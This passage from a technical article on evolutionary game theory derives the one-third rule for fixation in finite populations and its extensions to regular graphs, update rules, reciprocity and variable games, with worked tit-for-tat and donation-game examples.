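In a population of ten, the process spends ten steps with one A-player, of which 1.8 are effective. It spends 1.11 steps with nine A-players, of which 0.2 are effective. The number of effective steps falls linearly as A becomes more common.

At each of these steps one can count opponents. With j A-players present, an A-player has j − 1 opponents of its own kind and N − j of the other, and a B-player has j and N − j − 1. Ohtsuki and colleagues weighted these counts by the effective steps and added them up. The totals are in the following proportions:

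| | meets A | meets B |
|---|---|---|
| A-player | N − 2 | 2N − 1 |
| B-player | N + 1 | 2N − 4 |

These are the coefficients in the condition for finite N. In a large population, both kinds of player meet B twice as often as A over the course of an invasion, so A earns (a + 2b)/3 on average and B earns (c + 2d)/3. The one-third rule is a comparison of these two averages.

The count assumes a neutral mutant, but it is still accurate to first order in w under weak selection. Selection changes the number of visits by an amount proportional to w, and each visit's effect on the outcome is also proportional to w, so the correction is of order w².

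Pfaffelhuber and Vogt (2018), in *Populations under frequency-dependent selection and genetic drift*, derive the rule from family trees. In outline, selection acts when an A-player and a B-player compete for a place, and their payoffs depend on a third individual, the opponent. They trace the lines of descent of all three back to the time of the mutation. Every A-player descends from the one mutant, so the opponent plays A only if its line joins the A-player's. It plays B if its line joins the B-player's or stays separate from both. Without selection these three cases have equal weight, so the opponent is again an A-player one time in three.

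### A weighted average over all shares

In a large population the sum over i becomes an integral over the share x of A-players. A is favoured to invade if

∫ (1 − x) × (A's payoff advantage at share x) dx > 0,

where x runs from 0 to 1. With two players per game, A's advantage is a straight line in x. The weighted average of a straight line is its value at the weighted average share, and with weights of 1 − x that share is 1/3. So it is enough to ask whether A does better than B when a third of the population plays A. The integral version of the one-half rule in the previous section has equal weights, and the average share is then 1/2.

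Ohtsuki and colleagues point out that the rule lets an experimenter compare the fitness of the two types in a large population with a third of one and two thirds of the other, which is much easier than measuring a fixation probability directly. The direct measurement would require repeating the invasion about as many times as there are individuals in the population.

The integral also works when the advantage is not linear, though the threshold is then usually not 1/3. Diploid organisms, which carry two copies of each gene, are one example. Hashimoto and Aihara found in 2009 that the threshold for x*, measured as a share of individuals playing A, is 2/5 if one copy of the gene for A makes its carrier play A, and 3/10 if it takes two. Pfaffelhuber and Wakolbinger (2018), in *Fixation probabilities and hitting times for low levels of frequency-dependent selection*, recover both numbers from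 the same integral, with x as the share of the gene. A gene that needs two copies has almost no effect while it is rare, unlike one that needs a single copy, so the early part of the invasion, where A is at a disadvantage, contributes less to the integral. But the share of individuals playing A also lags behind the share of the gene, and the net effect is a stricter threshold.

### Starting with more than one mutant

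Pfaffelhuber and Wakolbinger also let A start from any share x. A neutral strategy takes over with probability x. Under weak selection, A takes over with a probability of about

x + αx(1 − x) × (A's payoff advantage at share (1 + x)/3),

where α is the selection intensity scaled by population size. A therefore does better than a neutral strategy exactly when x* < (1 + x)/3. For a very small x this is the one-third rule.

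The fraction comes from the same kind of count. The number of effective visits is now highest at the starting share, x, and falls in a straight line to zero at shares 0 and 1. Plotted against the share, these weights form a triangle with corners at 0, x and 1. The mean of a triangular distribution is the average of its corner positions, which here is (0 + x + 1)/3.

If half the population starts with A, the threshold is 1/2, the same as in the one-half rule. If nearly everyone starts with A, the threshold is 2/3. This is the one-third rule applied to B, since a lone B-mutant is favoured to invade if x* is above 2/3.

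At n = 2.75 rounds, the payoffs in the running example are a = 8.25, b = 1.75, c = 6.75 and d = 2.75, and the barrier is 0.4. Tit-for-tat passes the one-half rule because a + b = 10 exceeds c + d = 9.5, but it fails the one-third rule because a + 2b = 11.75 is less than c + 2d = 12.25. With N = 100 and w = 0.001, the probability of taking over is about 0.0099 for a lone tit-for-tat player among defectors and about 0.0097 for a lone defector among tit-for-tat players. Both are below the neutral probability of 0.01.

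Tit-for-tat's prospects improve if it starts with a larger group. At a barrier of 0.4, the condition x* < (1 + x)/3 holds for starting shares above 0.2. A starting share of 30% is still below the barrier, so tit-for-tat would disappear in an infinite population. In a large finite population under weak selection, its chance of taking over is slightly more than 30%.

### Three thresholds for reciprocity

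The rounds in the running example can be translated into benefits and costs. Suppose that a player who helps pays a cost and gives the partner a benefit, and that another round follows with probability q (the δ of the first section). Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, compares tit-for-tat with always-defect in this game. Two tit-for-tat players help each other for 1/(1 − q) rounds on average, and in a mixed pair only the first round produces any payoff:

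a = (benefit − cost)/(1 − q), b = −cost, c = benefit, d = 0.

A player who switches to tit-for-tat among defectors loses d − b, the cost of helping once. Each threshold sets how large a − c must be compared with that cost.

| Property of tit-for-tat | Condition | Benefit/cost must exceed | At q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can sustain itself once common | a − c > 0 | 1/q | 1.25 |
| Risk-dominant | a − c > cost | (2 − q)/q | 1.5 |
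| Favoured to invade | a − c > 2 × cost | (3 − 2q)/q | 1.75 |

At q = 0.8, a pair plays five rounds on average. If helping costs 1 and is worth 1.6 to the partner, the barrier is about 0.42. Tit-for-tat is risk-dominant, but a lone tit-for-tat player is less likely to take over than a neutral mutant. The three benefit-to-cost thresholds get closer together as interactions get longer. They are 2, 3 and 4 at q = 0.5, and about 1.11, 1.22 and 1.33 at q = 0.9. The extra requirement for invasion is therefore small in long relationships.

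The same numbers apply to indirect reciprocity, where people help strangers unless they know them to be defectors. Nowak shows that if q is the probability of knowing another person's reputation, the payoff matrix is the same up to a constant factor. Although the first calculation covers only tit-for-tat and always-defect, Nowak regards the 1/q condition as necessary for direct reciprocity in general, arguing that if tit-for-tat cannot withstand constant defection, no cooperative strategy can.

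### Evolutionary stability in finite populations

Maynard Smith and Price's evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) is one that selection protects, once everyone uses it, against a very small share of mutants in an infinite population. B is an ESS against A if d > b, or if d = b and c > a. By this standard always-defect is an ESS however many rounds the game lasts. But selection can still favour its replacement by tit-for-tat, so Nowak and colleagues proposed a stricter definition for finite populations. B is ESS_N, evolutionarily stable in a population of N, if two conditions hold:

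- A single A-mutant has lower fitness than the B-players around it: b(N − 1) < c + d(N − 2).
- A single A-mutant is less likely to take over than a neutral one, ρ_A < 1/N. Under weak selection this means a(N − 2) + b(2N − 1) < c(N + 1) + d(2N − 4).

For a large population, these conditions become d > b and x* > 1/3. An ordinary ESS may therefore fail to be ESS_N. In *Transforming the Dilemma*, Taylor and Nowak (2007) repeat this point as a warning about their own stability results for infinite populations.

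In the running example, tit-for-tat and always-defect are both ordinary ESSs above two rounds. But in a large population, always-defect is the only ESS_N of the two up to 2.25 rounds, where the barrier is 2/3. Both strategies are ESS_N between 2.25 and 3 rounds, and above 3 rounds only tit-for-tat is. In a population of four, tit-for-tat is ESS_N only above 4.125 rounds, and always-defect is ESS_N up to 6.75 rounds.

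*Stochastic evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (2026) applies the definition's two conditions, which it calls invasion resistance and replacement resistance, to three-strategy games on random networks. Chalub and Souza extend the concept from uniform populations to mixtures of two strategies. They find that some mixtures that are stable under the replicator equation do not persist in the corresponding way in the Moran process, even in large populations.

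### Small populations against large ones

In a very small population, success depends on doing better than one's opponent, because the opponent is a large part of the competition. Chalub and Souza (2025), in *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games*, call a strategy insuperable if a player who uses it never earns less than the opponent in the same game. With two strategies, A is insuperable if b is at least c. In a population of two where fitness equals payoff, A takes over with probability b/(b + c). In the ten-round game, this probability is 9/23, or about 0.39, for tit-for-tat, compared with 0.5 for a neutral mutant.

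The insuperable strategy can be a poor choice by other standards. Suppose an action adds 1 to a player's own payoff and 9 to the partner's. If the baseline payoff is 1, and A players withhold the action while B players perform it, the payoffs are a = 1, b = 10, c = 2 and d = 11. Performing the action earns a player 1 more whatever the partner does, yet a player who withholds it never earns less than the partner.

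Chalub and Souza prove that in such games, where B is always the better reply but A is insuperable, there are two critical population sizes, (d − a)/(d − b) and (d − a)/(c − a). Whatever number it starts from, A is more likely than a neutral strategy to take over in populations smaller than both sizes, and less likely in populations larger than both. In this example both sizes are 10. A player who performs the action gains 1 per game, while the 9 units given away are spread over N − 1 competitors, who each gain 9/(N − 1) on average. The player's own gain is larger than this only when N is above 10.

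Their other example is the hawk–dove game, a contest over something worth 3 in which two hawks fight at a cost of 10 to the loser. Hawks earn −3.5 on average against each other and 3 against doves; doves earn 0 against hawks and 1.5 against each other. This is not a coordination game, but a + 2b > c + 2d still decides whether a lone mutant is favoured. For a lone hawk the two sides are 2.5 and 3, so in a large population it is not. In small populations it is, because a hawk never earns less than a dove it meets. With selection of strength 1/N, Chalub and Souza find that the hawk's advantage over a neutral mutant lasts up to N = 13. (For vanishingly weak selection, the condition for finite N puts the change at 20.)

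At N = 13 the difference from the neutral probability is only about 0.001, which would be very hard to detect in nature. Chalub and Souza also note that there is little evidence on how aggression varies with population size. Members of small populations are often relatives, which tends to reduce aggression and may cancel the effect.

### How much "favoured" amounts to

The condition ρ_A > 1/N means that selection favors the fixation of A, but it gives little indication of how strongly. In the ten-round game with N = 100 and w = 0.0001, ρ_A is about 0.0102, compared with 0.01 for a neutral mutant. Roughly 99 out of 100 tit-for-tat mutants therefore leave no descendants in the long run, about the same as for neutral mutants.

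The comparison with 1/N is easier to understand in terms of rates. If a fraction u of births are mutants, a population of N produces about Nu mutants per generation, so successful takeovers start at a rate of Nuρ_A. For neutral mutants, ρ_A = 1/N and this rate equals u. With u = 1/100,000, the average wait is 100,000 generations for a neutral replacement and about 98,000 for tit-for-tat to replace defection.

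The effect can also be very large. Nowak and colleagues consider a mutant with c = 0 and an enormous a. Once there are two A-players, A is practically certain to win, so its fixation depends on whether the first mutant reproduces before it dies. Under weak selection the chance of this is close to 1/2, so ρ_A approaches 1/2 however large the population, even though B is an ordinary ESS.

For fixed payoffs and fixed w, however, ρ_A goes to zero as N grows if d > b. The one-third rule applies only while Nw is small.

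The rule can fail when selection is stronger, as in a game from Taylor and colleagues with a = 2.9, b = 1.8, c = 2.2 and d = 2. Its barrier is 2/9, well below 1/3, and under very weak selection A is favoured to invade in any population of more than six. But when fitness equals payoff, A is favoured only in populations of 10 to 76. In smaller populations, B-players gain too much from the A-players they meet, and in larger ones too few A lineages get past the barrier.

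## The one-third rule on graphs

Few real populations are well mixed. Plants compete with the plants next to them, and people mostly copy people they know. Evolutionary graph theory represents such local interaction with a network in which each individual occupies a node, plays the game with the individuals linked to it, called its neighbours, and competes with them for space. On a regular graph, everyone has the same number of neighbours, k. A well-mixed population is the extreme case in which everyone is everyone else's neighbour.

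Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, derived a version of the one-third rule for regular graphs. Their main process is death–birth updating:

1. Each individual adds up its payoffs from its k neighbours. This total replaces the average payoff in the fitness formula of the Moran process.
2. A random individual dies.
3. Its neighbours compete for the empty place, each with a chance proportional to its fitness. The winner's offspring moves in and has its parent's strategy.

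When strategies spread by reproduction on a graph, local interaction can change which one wins, because offspring settle next to their parents and players of the same type end up side by side. On Ellison's ring of best-reply players, local interaction made selection faster but did not change the winner.

### Who lives next to whom

The number of A-players fully describes the state of a well-mixed population, but on a graph their arrangement also matters, so a population of N individuals has 2^N possible states. The descendants of one mutant soon break up into irregular patches, which makes it impractical to calculate the fixation probability exactly on most graphs.

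Pair approximation tracks pairs of linked players instead of the arrangement of strategies across the whole graph. Let x be the share of A-players, s_A the probability that a neighbour of an A-player plays A, and s_B the probability that a neighbour of a B-player plays A. The method assumes that only direct neighbours matter, so each neighbour of a B-player plays A with probability s_B, whatever that player's other neighbours play.

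Start without selection, and count the links between pairs of A-players. There are two ways in which this number can change.

- A B-player dies and an A-neighbour takes its place. The new A-player gains a link to every A-player around it. The winner is one of these, and each of the other k − 1 neighbours plays A with probability s_B, so the average gain is 1 + (k − 1)s_B.
- An A-player dies and a B-neighbour takes its place. The winner plays B, and each of the other k − 1 neighbours plays A with probability s_A, so the average loss is (k − 1)s_A.

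Without selection the two events are equally frequent. The number of A–A links therefore settles where the gain equals the loss:

(k − 1)s_A = (k − 1)s_B + 1.

If one neighbour of each player is left out, an A-player has on average exactly one more A-player among its remaining k − 1 neighbours than a B-player has, for any k and any share of A in the population. For example, with ten neighbours and A at 10% of the population, the expected share of A among a player's neighbours is 0.2 for an A-player (s_A) and about 0.089 for a B-player (s_B), so nine neighbours include on average 1.8 and 0.8 A-players respectively.

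*Evolutionary graph theory* (Ohtsuki, Pacheco and Nowak, 2007) explains the same result by common descent. A neighbour has probability 1/(k − 1) of sharing a recent common ancestor with the player, and therefore the same strategy. Otherwise the neighbour is like a random member of the population.

Weak selection barely disturbs this pattern. Every birth and death rearranges the links, while selection changes the overall share x only at a rate proportional to w. The local densities s_A and s_B therefore settle long before selection shifts x much, so one can treat the equation above as always true. That leaves x as the only variable, as in a well-mixed population.

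### From neighbours to takeover

Selection makes a difference only where an A-player and a B-player compete for the same empty place. Ohtsuki and colleagues averaged the rivals' payoffs over all such contests, using the local densities. For small w, the expected change in x per time step is

w × (k − 2)/[k(k − 1)N] × x(1 − x)(αx + β),

where

α = (k + 1)(k − 2)(a − b − c + d)
β = (k + 1)a + (k² − k − 1)b − c − (k² − 1)d.

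The variance of the change, which measures drift, is 2(k − 2)/[(k − 1)N²] × x(1 − x). A diffusion approximation then treats x as a continuous quantity that selection pushes and drift scatters. The factor x(1 − x) is in both expressions, so what remains of selection relative to drift is the straight line αx + β. If A starts at share x, its probability of taking over is about

x + (wN/6k) × x(1 − x)[α + 3β + αx].

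A lone mutant starts at x = 1/N, where the last term is negligible, so A is favoured to invade if α + 3β is positive. Written out, this is

(k² + 2k + 1)a + (2k² − 2k − 1)b > (k² − k + 1)c + (2k² + k − 1)d.

The calculation only works for k ≥ 3, because both the expected change and the variance vanish at k = 2. A separate exact calculation for the ring gives the same inequality with k = 2.

For large k only the terms with k² matter, and the condition becomes a + 2b > c + 2d, the one-third rule of the previous section. For smaller k, the coefficients on each side still add up to 3k². Dividing by that number gives a comparison of two weighted averages, one for each type:

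| Neighbours k | A-player's weight on a (rest on b) | B-player's weight on c (rest on d) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Very large | 1/3 | 1/3 |

In a large well-mixed population, both types meet A a third of the time over the course of an invasion. On a graph, A-players get more of their payoff from their own kind, and so do B-players. The gap between the two weights is always 1/k. (These weights are close to meeting frequencies but not identical to them, since they also reflect where on the graph the contests take place.)

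### The same rule with different payoffs

The condition looks complicated, but it is the ordinary one-third rule for a slightly different game. Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, found that under weak selection the average share of each strategy on a large regular graph follows a replicator equation with changed payoffs. With two strategies the new matrix is

| | against A | against B |
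|---|---|---|
| A earns | a | b + H |
| B earns | c − H | d |

and for death–birth updating

H = [(k + 1)a + b − c − (k + 1)d]/[(k + 1)(k − 2)].

Payoffs between players of the same type do not change. When an A-player meets a B-player, H, which can be negative, is added to A's payoff and subtracted from B's. The two payoffs still add up to b + c. *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups* (2022) points out that mixed pairs therefore contribute the same amount to the average payoff as before. As k grows, H approaches zero and the game approaches the well-mixed game.

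To check the algebra, apply the one-third rule to the new matrix:

a + 2(b + H) > (c − H) + 2d, or a + 2b − c − 2d + 3H > 0.

Multiplying by (k + 1)(k − 2) = k² − k − 2 gives the four coefficients from the diffusion calculation. The coefficient of a is k² − k − 2 + 3(k + 1) = k² + 2k + 1, and that of b is 2(k² − k − 2) + 3 = 2k² − 2k − 1. The coefficient of c is −(k² − k − 2) − 3 = −(k² − k + 1), and that of d is −2(k² − k − 2) − 3(k + 1) = −(2k² + k − 1).

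The square bracket in the replicator equation of the first section was (a − b − c + d)x + b − d. On the graph it becomes (a − b − c + d)x + b − d + H, so H acts as a bonus for A that is the same at every share. In a coordination game it moves the barrier from x* to

x* − H/(a − b − c + d).

A is favoured to invade if this new barrier is below 1/3. The formula for other starting shares also carries over, so a group that starts at share x does better than a neutral strategy if the new barrier is below (1 + x)/3.

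### What "one third" now refers to

For tit-for-tat against always-defect, the death–birth condition simplifies to

n > (6k² − 6k + 3)/[2(k + 1)²].

| Neighbours k | Average rounds needed | Well-mixed barrier x* at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.22 | none: defection is always better |
| 4 | 1.50 | none: defection is always better |
| 6 | 1.87 | none: defection is always better |
| 8 | 2.09 | 0.84 |
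| 10 | 2.24 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 2.59 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.91 | 0.35 |
| Very large | 3 | 1/3 |

With ten neighbours, 2.24 rounds are enough instead of 3. In a well-mixed population, tit-for-tat would do better than defection in games of this length only if its share of the population were above about 0.67, yet a lone tit-for-tat player on the graph is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant. With seven neighbours or fewer, selection favours the invasion of tit-for-tat even in some games so short that defection is always the better reply.

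On a graph, "one third" therefore refers to the barrier of the transformed matrix, not to x* of the original game. At 2.5 rounds and k = 10, H is about 0.57. The transformed payoffs are 7.5 and 2.07 for tit-for-tat and 5.93 and 2.5 for defection, and the barrier drops from 1/2 to 0.22. At 2.24 rounds it drops from 0.67 to 1/3. Above 4.23 rounds, b + H is larger than d, so tit-for-tat does better whatever its share of the population, and there is no barrier.

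Under death–birth updating, 1/3 cannot simply be replaced by another fixed threshold for each k, because x* alone does not determine whether a strategy is favoured to invade. For example, adding 5 to a player's payoff for each meeting with a defector in the earlier 2.5-round game gives a = 7.5, b = 6.5, c = 6.5 and d = 7.5. In a well-mixed population, both types meet defectors equally often, so the addition makes no difference and x* is still 1/2. On the graph, defectors have more defecting neighbours than tit-for-tat players do, so they collect more of the extra payoff. H falls to zero, the barrier on the graph returns to 1/2, and tit-for-tat is no longer favoured to invade.

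In the original game at 2.5 rounds, with N = 500 and w = 0.0001, the formula gives a lone tit-for-tat player about a 0.0021 probability of taking over, compared with 0.002 for a neutral mutant.

### Helping neighbours without reciprocity

The best-known result of the 2006 paper concerns the donation game, which is the helping game of the previous section without repetition. A cooperator helps every neighbour, and a defector helps nobody. The payoffs are a = benefit − cost, b = −cost, c = benefit and d = 0.

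Consider a cooperator and a defector competing for an empty place. Both were neighbours of the individual who died, so whatever that individual gave them is the same for both and cancels out. Among their other k − 1 neighbours, the cooperator has on average one more cooperator than the defector has, which is worth one extra benefit. But the cooperator also pays the cost k times, once for each neighbour. The cooperator therefore has the higher payoff if the benefit is larger than k costs:

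benefit/cost > k.

The general condition gives the same answer. The two weights on the benefit differ by 1/k, so the comparison becomes benefit/k > cost. With four neighbours, for example, the benefit must be more than four times the cost.

In the donation game, switching from defection to cooperation lowers a player's payoff by the same amount whatever the partner does. The transformed game has the same property, so on the graph one strategy is better whatever share of the population cooperates, and there is no barrier. If benefit/cost is above k, the number of neighbours, a lone cooperator among defectors is favoured and a lone defector among cooperators is not. Below k, the reverse is true. Ohtsuki and colleagues compare this rule with Hamilton's rule from kin selection theory, under which helping evolves if benefit/cost exceeds 1/r, where r is the relatedness of the two individuals. In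 this comparison k corresponds to 1/r, so having more neighbours is like being less related to them.

Giving help to the wrong people weakens the effect. Ohtsuki, Pacheco and Nowak separate the partners in the game from the competitors for space. If each individual has h partners and g competitors, and l individuals are both, cooperation needs

benefit/cost > hg/l.

With ten partners, ten competitors and complete overlap, the threshold is 10. If only five of the ten partners are also competitors, it is 20. If the overlap is small compared with h or g, the population behaves as if it were well mixed, and the ordinary one-third rule applies. Neighbours become similar only through the links along which offspring spread, not through playing with each other.

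### Why the order of birth and death matters

On a graph, the order of birth and death can determine whether selection can favour cooperation, though it makes almost no difference in a well-mixed population. Ohtsuki and colleagues compared death–birth updating with two other rules. Under birth–death updating, an individual from anywhere in the population reproduces with probability proportional to fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. Under imitation, a random individual either keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour, with probabilities proportional to fitness.

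The conditions for A to be favoured to invade are

- imitation: (k² + 4k + 3)a + (2k² + 2k − 3)b > (k² + k + 3)c + (2k² + 5k − 3)d
- birth–death: (k + 1)a + (2k − 1)b > (k + 1)c + (2k − 1)d.

Each is again the one-third rule for a transformed matrix, with its own H:

| Update rule | H | Donation game: benefit/cost must exceed | Tit-for-tat at k = 10: rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death–birth | [(k + 1)a + b − c − (k + 1)d]/[(k + 1)(k − 2)] | k | 2.24 |
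| Imitation | [(k + 3)a + 3b − 3c − (k + 3)d]/[(k + 3)(k − 2)] | k + 2 | 2.34 |
| Birth–death | (a + b − c − d)/(k − 2) | no ratio is enough | 2.86 |
| Well-mixed population | 0 | no ratio is enough | 3 |

Under birth–death updating, the relevant competition is between a cooperator and a neighbouring defector. The cooperator has one more cooperator among its other k − 1 neighbours than the defector has among its own, but the defector also has the cooperator itself as a neighbour. Both therefore receive the same help, but only the cooperator loses payoff by helping. Under death–birth updating, the rivals are both neighbours of an empty site. *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (2024) describes death–birth selection as competition between an individual and its neighbours' neighbours. A cooperator's help to its direct neighbours therefore goes less often to its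 rivals.

Imitation is similar to death–birth updating, except that the individual who might change strategy also competes with its neighbours, using its own payoff. A defector next to a cluster of cooperators earns a high payoff and so tends to stay a defector. Mathematically, each individual is also its own neighbour. Counting this link twice, once for each end, gives every individual k + 2 links, and the rule has the same form as before.

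Ohtsuki and Nowak interpret H as the sum of two effects. The first, a − d, is how much more A earns than B when each is surrounded by its own kind. The second, b − c, which they call spite, is how much more A earns than B when the two meet. Under birth–death updating, both effects count equally. Under death–birth updating, the first counts k + 1 times as much as the second, so a graph helps strategies that do well among themselves.

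For a coordination game, the two processes can therefore move the barrier in opposite directions. Ohtsuki and Nowak's example sets b = 0, c = 1 and d = 2 and leaves a free. If a = 2.75, players earn more when everyone plays A than when everyone plays B, but B is risk-dominant, and the well-mixed barrier is 0.53. On a graph with three neighbours per player, the barrier falls to 0.40 under death–birth updating and rises to 0.60 under birth–death updating. Ohtsuki and Nowak also considered pairwise comparison, in which a random player compares payoffs with a random neighbour and is more likely to copy a neighbour who earned more. Under weak selection, this process leads to the same equation as birth–death updating.

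Under birth–death updating, the rule can still be stated in terms of the original barrier x*: A is favoured to invade if x* is below (k + 1)/(3k). This threshold is 0.44 with three neighbours and 0.37 with ten. The graph therefore helps tit-for-tat a little, even though it doesn't help unconditional cooperators.

These results are hard to apply because biologists and social scientists rarely know which update rule a population follows. If people consider all their contacts when they revise their strategy, as under death–birth updating, a sparse network can support cooperation. If they compare themselves with one contact at a time, as under pairwise comparison, theory predicts that the same network cannot support unconditional cooperation.

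### Reciprocity and networks together

Ohtsuki and Nowak (2007), in *Direct Reciprocity on Graphs*, combined the two ways of sustaining cooperation. Neighbours play the repeated donation game from the previous section, in which another round follows with probability q. Putting its payoffs into the transformed matrix gives the benefit/cost ratio above which a lone tit-for-tat player is favoured to invade:

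| q | Death–birth, k = 3 | Death–birth, k = 10 | Death–birth, k = 100 | Birth–death, k = 3 | Well-mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.67 | 7.21 | 21.72 | 21.25 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 1.72 | 2.79 | 3.83 | 3.25 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 1.12 | 1.24 | 1.32 | 1.25 | 1.33 |

When partners seldom meet again, cooperation depends mainly on the network. At q = 0.1 and three neighbours, the threshold is 2.67, only slightly below the 3 that unconditional cooperators need. When partners usually meet again, reciprocity is the main support for cooperation, and the number of neighbours hardly matters. Either mechanism can sustain cooperation on its own if it is strong.

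With three neighbours and q = 0.5, birth–death updating lowers the threshold ratio for tit-for-tat to invade from 4 to 3.25, but raises the threshold for it to sustain itself once common from 2 to 2.5. This is because H is positive under this rule only if A is risk-dominant, which here requires a ratio above 3. The graph therefore helps tit-for-tat when the ratio is above 3 and helps defection when it is below 3.

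On a graph, tit-for-tat can also do better than defection whatever its share of the population, which is impossible in a well-mixed population however large the benefit. With ten neighbours, q = 0.5 and death–birth updating, this happens when benefit/cost exceeds 5.29.

Large neighbourhoods also make it harder for cooperation to spread if people lose track of who did what. Ohtsuki and Nowak let the chance that a tit-for-tat player makes the wrong move grow with the number of partners, up to 1/2, at which point the player acts at random. If this chance is 1/4 with ten partners, the game goes on indefinitely and updating is death–birth, tit-for-tat is favoured to invade when the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeds 1.29 with three neighbours, 2.79 with ten and 23.5 with a hundred. These thresholds depend on an invented error curve, but without errors the ratio in an indefinite game would only need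 to exceed 1, whatever the number of neighbours.

### Simulations and the limits of pair approximation

Ohtsuki and colleagues tested the rule benefit/cost > k in computer simulations. They placed one cooperator at random among defectors in populations of 100 and 500, set w = 0.01, and counted how often cooperation took over in a million runs for each setting. The graphs were rings, lattices, random regular graphs, random graphs and scale-free networks, in which a few individuals have very many links. The average number of neighbours ranged from 2 to 10. At N = 100, a million runs are enough to estimate a probability near 0.01 to within about 1% of its value, so the test could detect small departures.

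The agreement was good, but cooperators generally needed a ratio somewhat above k. The gap was largest for irregular graphs with an average of ten neighbours, and smaller at N = 500 than at N = 100. Ohtsuki and colleagues describe the rule as necessary but not sufficient.

Later exact results account for much of this gap. On a regular graph of any size, the condition for cooperation under death–birth updating is

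benefit × (N/k − 2) > cost × (N − 2),

as *Evolutionary Games on Isothermal Graphs* (2019) derives in a more general setting. With ten neighbours, the ratio must exceed 12.25 at N = 100 and 10.4 at N = 500. With four neighbours, the thresholds are 4.26 and 4.05. If the population is no larger than 2k, no ratio is enough, because helping neighbours then means helping too large a part of the competition.

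Yu-Ting Chen proved the condition for all regular graphs in *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs* (2011). Loops in the graph therefore do not affect the donation game, although pair approximation strictly requires a graph without them. *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* (Chen, McAvoy and Nowak, 2016) extended the analysis to any starting arrangement. Placing a second cooperator next to the first lowers the critical ratio in populations larger than 2k. As the population grows, the ratio tends to k for every arrangement. Under birth–death updating, selection opposes cooperation whatever the starting arrangement.

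The evidence for the full condition in a, b, c and d is weaker, because the 2006 simulations covered only the donation game. Pair approximation assumes an infinite regular graph without triangles, as Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026) explain in their review, *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*. This assumption is clearly wrong for friendship networks, where two friends of the same person are often friends with each other. Random regular graphs come closest to satisfying it, since short loops become rare as the graphs grow. Exact methods, which the next section covers, avoid the assumption but require much more computation.

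As in a well-mixed population, Nw also has to be much less than 1. Ohtsuki, Pacheco and Nowak found one exception, which is that their fixation formulas hold for any Nw if a − c = b − d and w is small. The donation game meets this condition, and simulations with w = 0.1 and up to 500 individuals matched the predicted threshold even when Nw was as high as 50. Tit-for-tat against always-defect does not meet it, so in a population of 500 the thresholds for the number of rounds are reliable only if w is well below 0.002. For lattices of three or more dimensions, Cox and Durrett (2015) found in *Evolutionary Games on the Torus with Weak Selection* that the form of the condition for a strategy to succeed depends on how w compares with 1/N.

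Ohtsuki and Nowak conjectured that their equation would still be a good approximation for many graphs on which people have different numbers of neighbours, with k replaced by the average number, but they could not prove it. Cassese (2018), in *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities*, studied networks made up of communities, each with its own k and few links to the others, and averaged H over the communities. Under death–birth updating, a benefit-to-cost ratio above the average number of neighbours is enough for cooperation to sustain itself, though a lower ratio may also be enough. If half the population has three neighbours and half has nine, the formula gives a threshold of 3.9, below the average of 6. Cassese recommends the approximation only for networks of at least 100,000 individuals.

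### Games that change between encounters

In all these models, neighbours play the same game every time. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Variable Games in Structured Populations* (Pi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lets each pair of neighbours switch between several games, as buyers and sellers of corn do when supply rises after the harvest and falls in winter. Each game lasts a random time before another replaces it, regardless of how the players behave. Over a long period, each game takes up a fixed share of the time.

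Pi and colleagues scale the payoffs so that a = 1 and d = 0 in every game. Under death–birth updating, A is then favoured to invade a large population if

(k² + 2k + 1) + (2k² − 2k − 1) × (average b) > (k² − k + 1) × (average c),

where the averages weight each game by its share of the time. This is the 2006 condition applied to the average game. Under weak selection only average payoffs affect the outcome, which is also why the average number of rounds was enough in the running example.

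In one example, each individual has eight neighbours. The first game has c = 0.8 and lasts 100 time units on average. The second is a Prisoner's Dilemma with b = −0.5 and c = 1.3. If the second game lasts 75 time units on average, A is favoured to invade once b in the first game exceeds about 0.01. If it lasts 125, b has to exceed 0.23. Shortening the harsher game therefore makes cooperation easier, even if the payoffs in both games stay the same.

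The best mix of games can also depend on how far cooperation has spread. With eight neighbours, b counts 55 times as much as c when A is very rare, and the ratio reverses when A is nearly universal. Games that protect cooperators from exploitation are therefore more useful early on, while games that make exploitation less tempting are more useful later.

Pi and colleagues simulated square lattices of 100 and 500 individuals, each with four or eight neighbours, using 500,000 runs per setting. The results agreed relatively well with the invasion condition. The simulations varied b and c separately, so they test more of the general condition than the donation game could. Pair approximation does not strictly apply to the lattice with eight neighbours, which contains many triangles, so the condition can remain a useful guide even where that approximation fails to hold exactly. The averaging works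 only if the games change for outside reasons, such as the seasons. If defection made the next game harsher, defectors and cooperators would face different mixes of games, and one average game could not represent both.

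## The one-half rule as a comparison of two invasions, and how structure shifts it

The one-third rule is about a single A-mutant invading a population of B-players. The one-half rule compares that invasion with the reverse, in which a single B-mutant invades a population of A-players. Both invasions pass through the same mixtures of A and B in opposite directions, so the ratio of their fixation probabilities is much simpler than either probability alone.

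### The ratio ρ_A/ρ_B

In the Moran process, the first A-player raises A's chance of taking over by ρ_A, and each later increment equals the previous one times the fitness ratio g_i/f_i. The last increment is the chance that A fails to take over although only one B-player is left. That is B's own fixation probability, ρ_B. So ρ_B is ρ_A times all the ratios g_i/f_i, or

ρ_A/ρ_B = (f_1/g_1) × (f_2/g_2) × … × (f_(N−1)/g_(N−1)).

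This is exact for any selection intensity, and every mixture of the two types contributes one factor.

If w is small, the logarithm of each factor is about w times A's payoff advantage, F_i − G_i. Adding these up gives

log(ρ_A/ρ_B) ≈ (w/2) × [(N − 2)(a − d) + N(b − c)],

so A is favoured in the long run when

a(N − 2) + bN > cN + d(N − 2).

In a large population this becomes a + b > c + d, or x* < 1/2.

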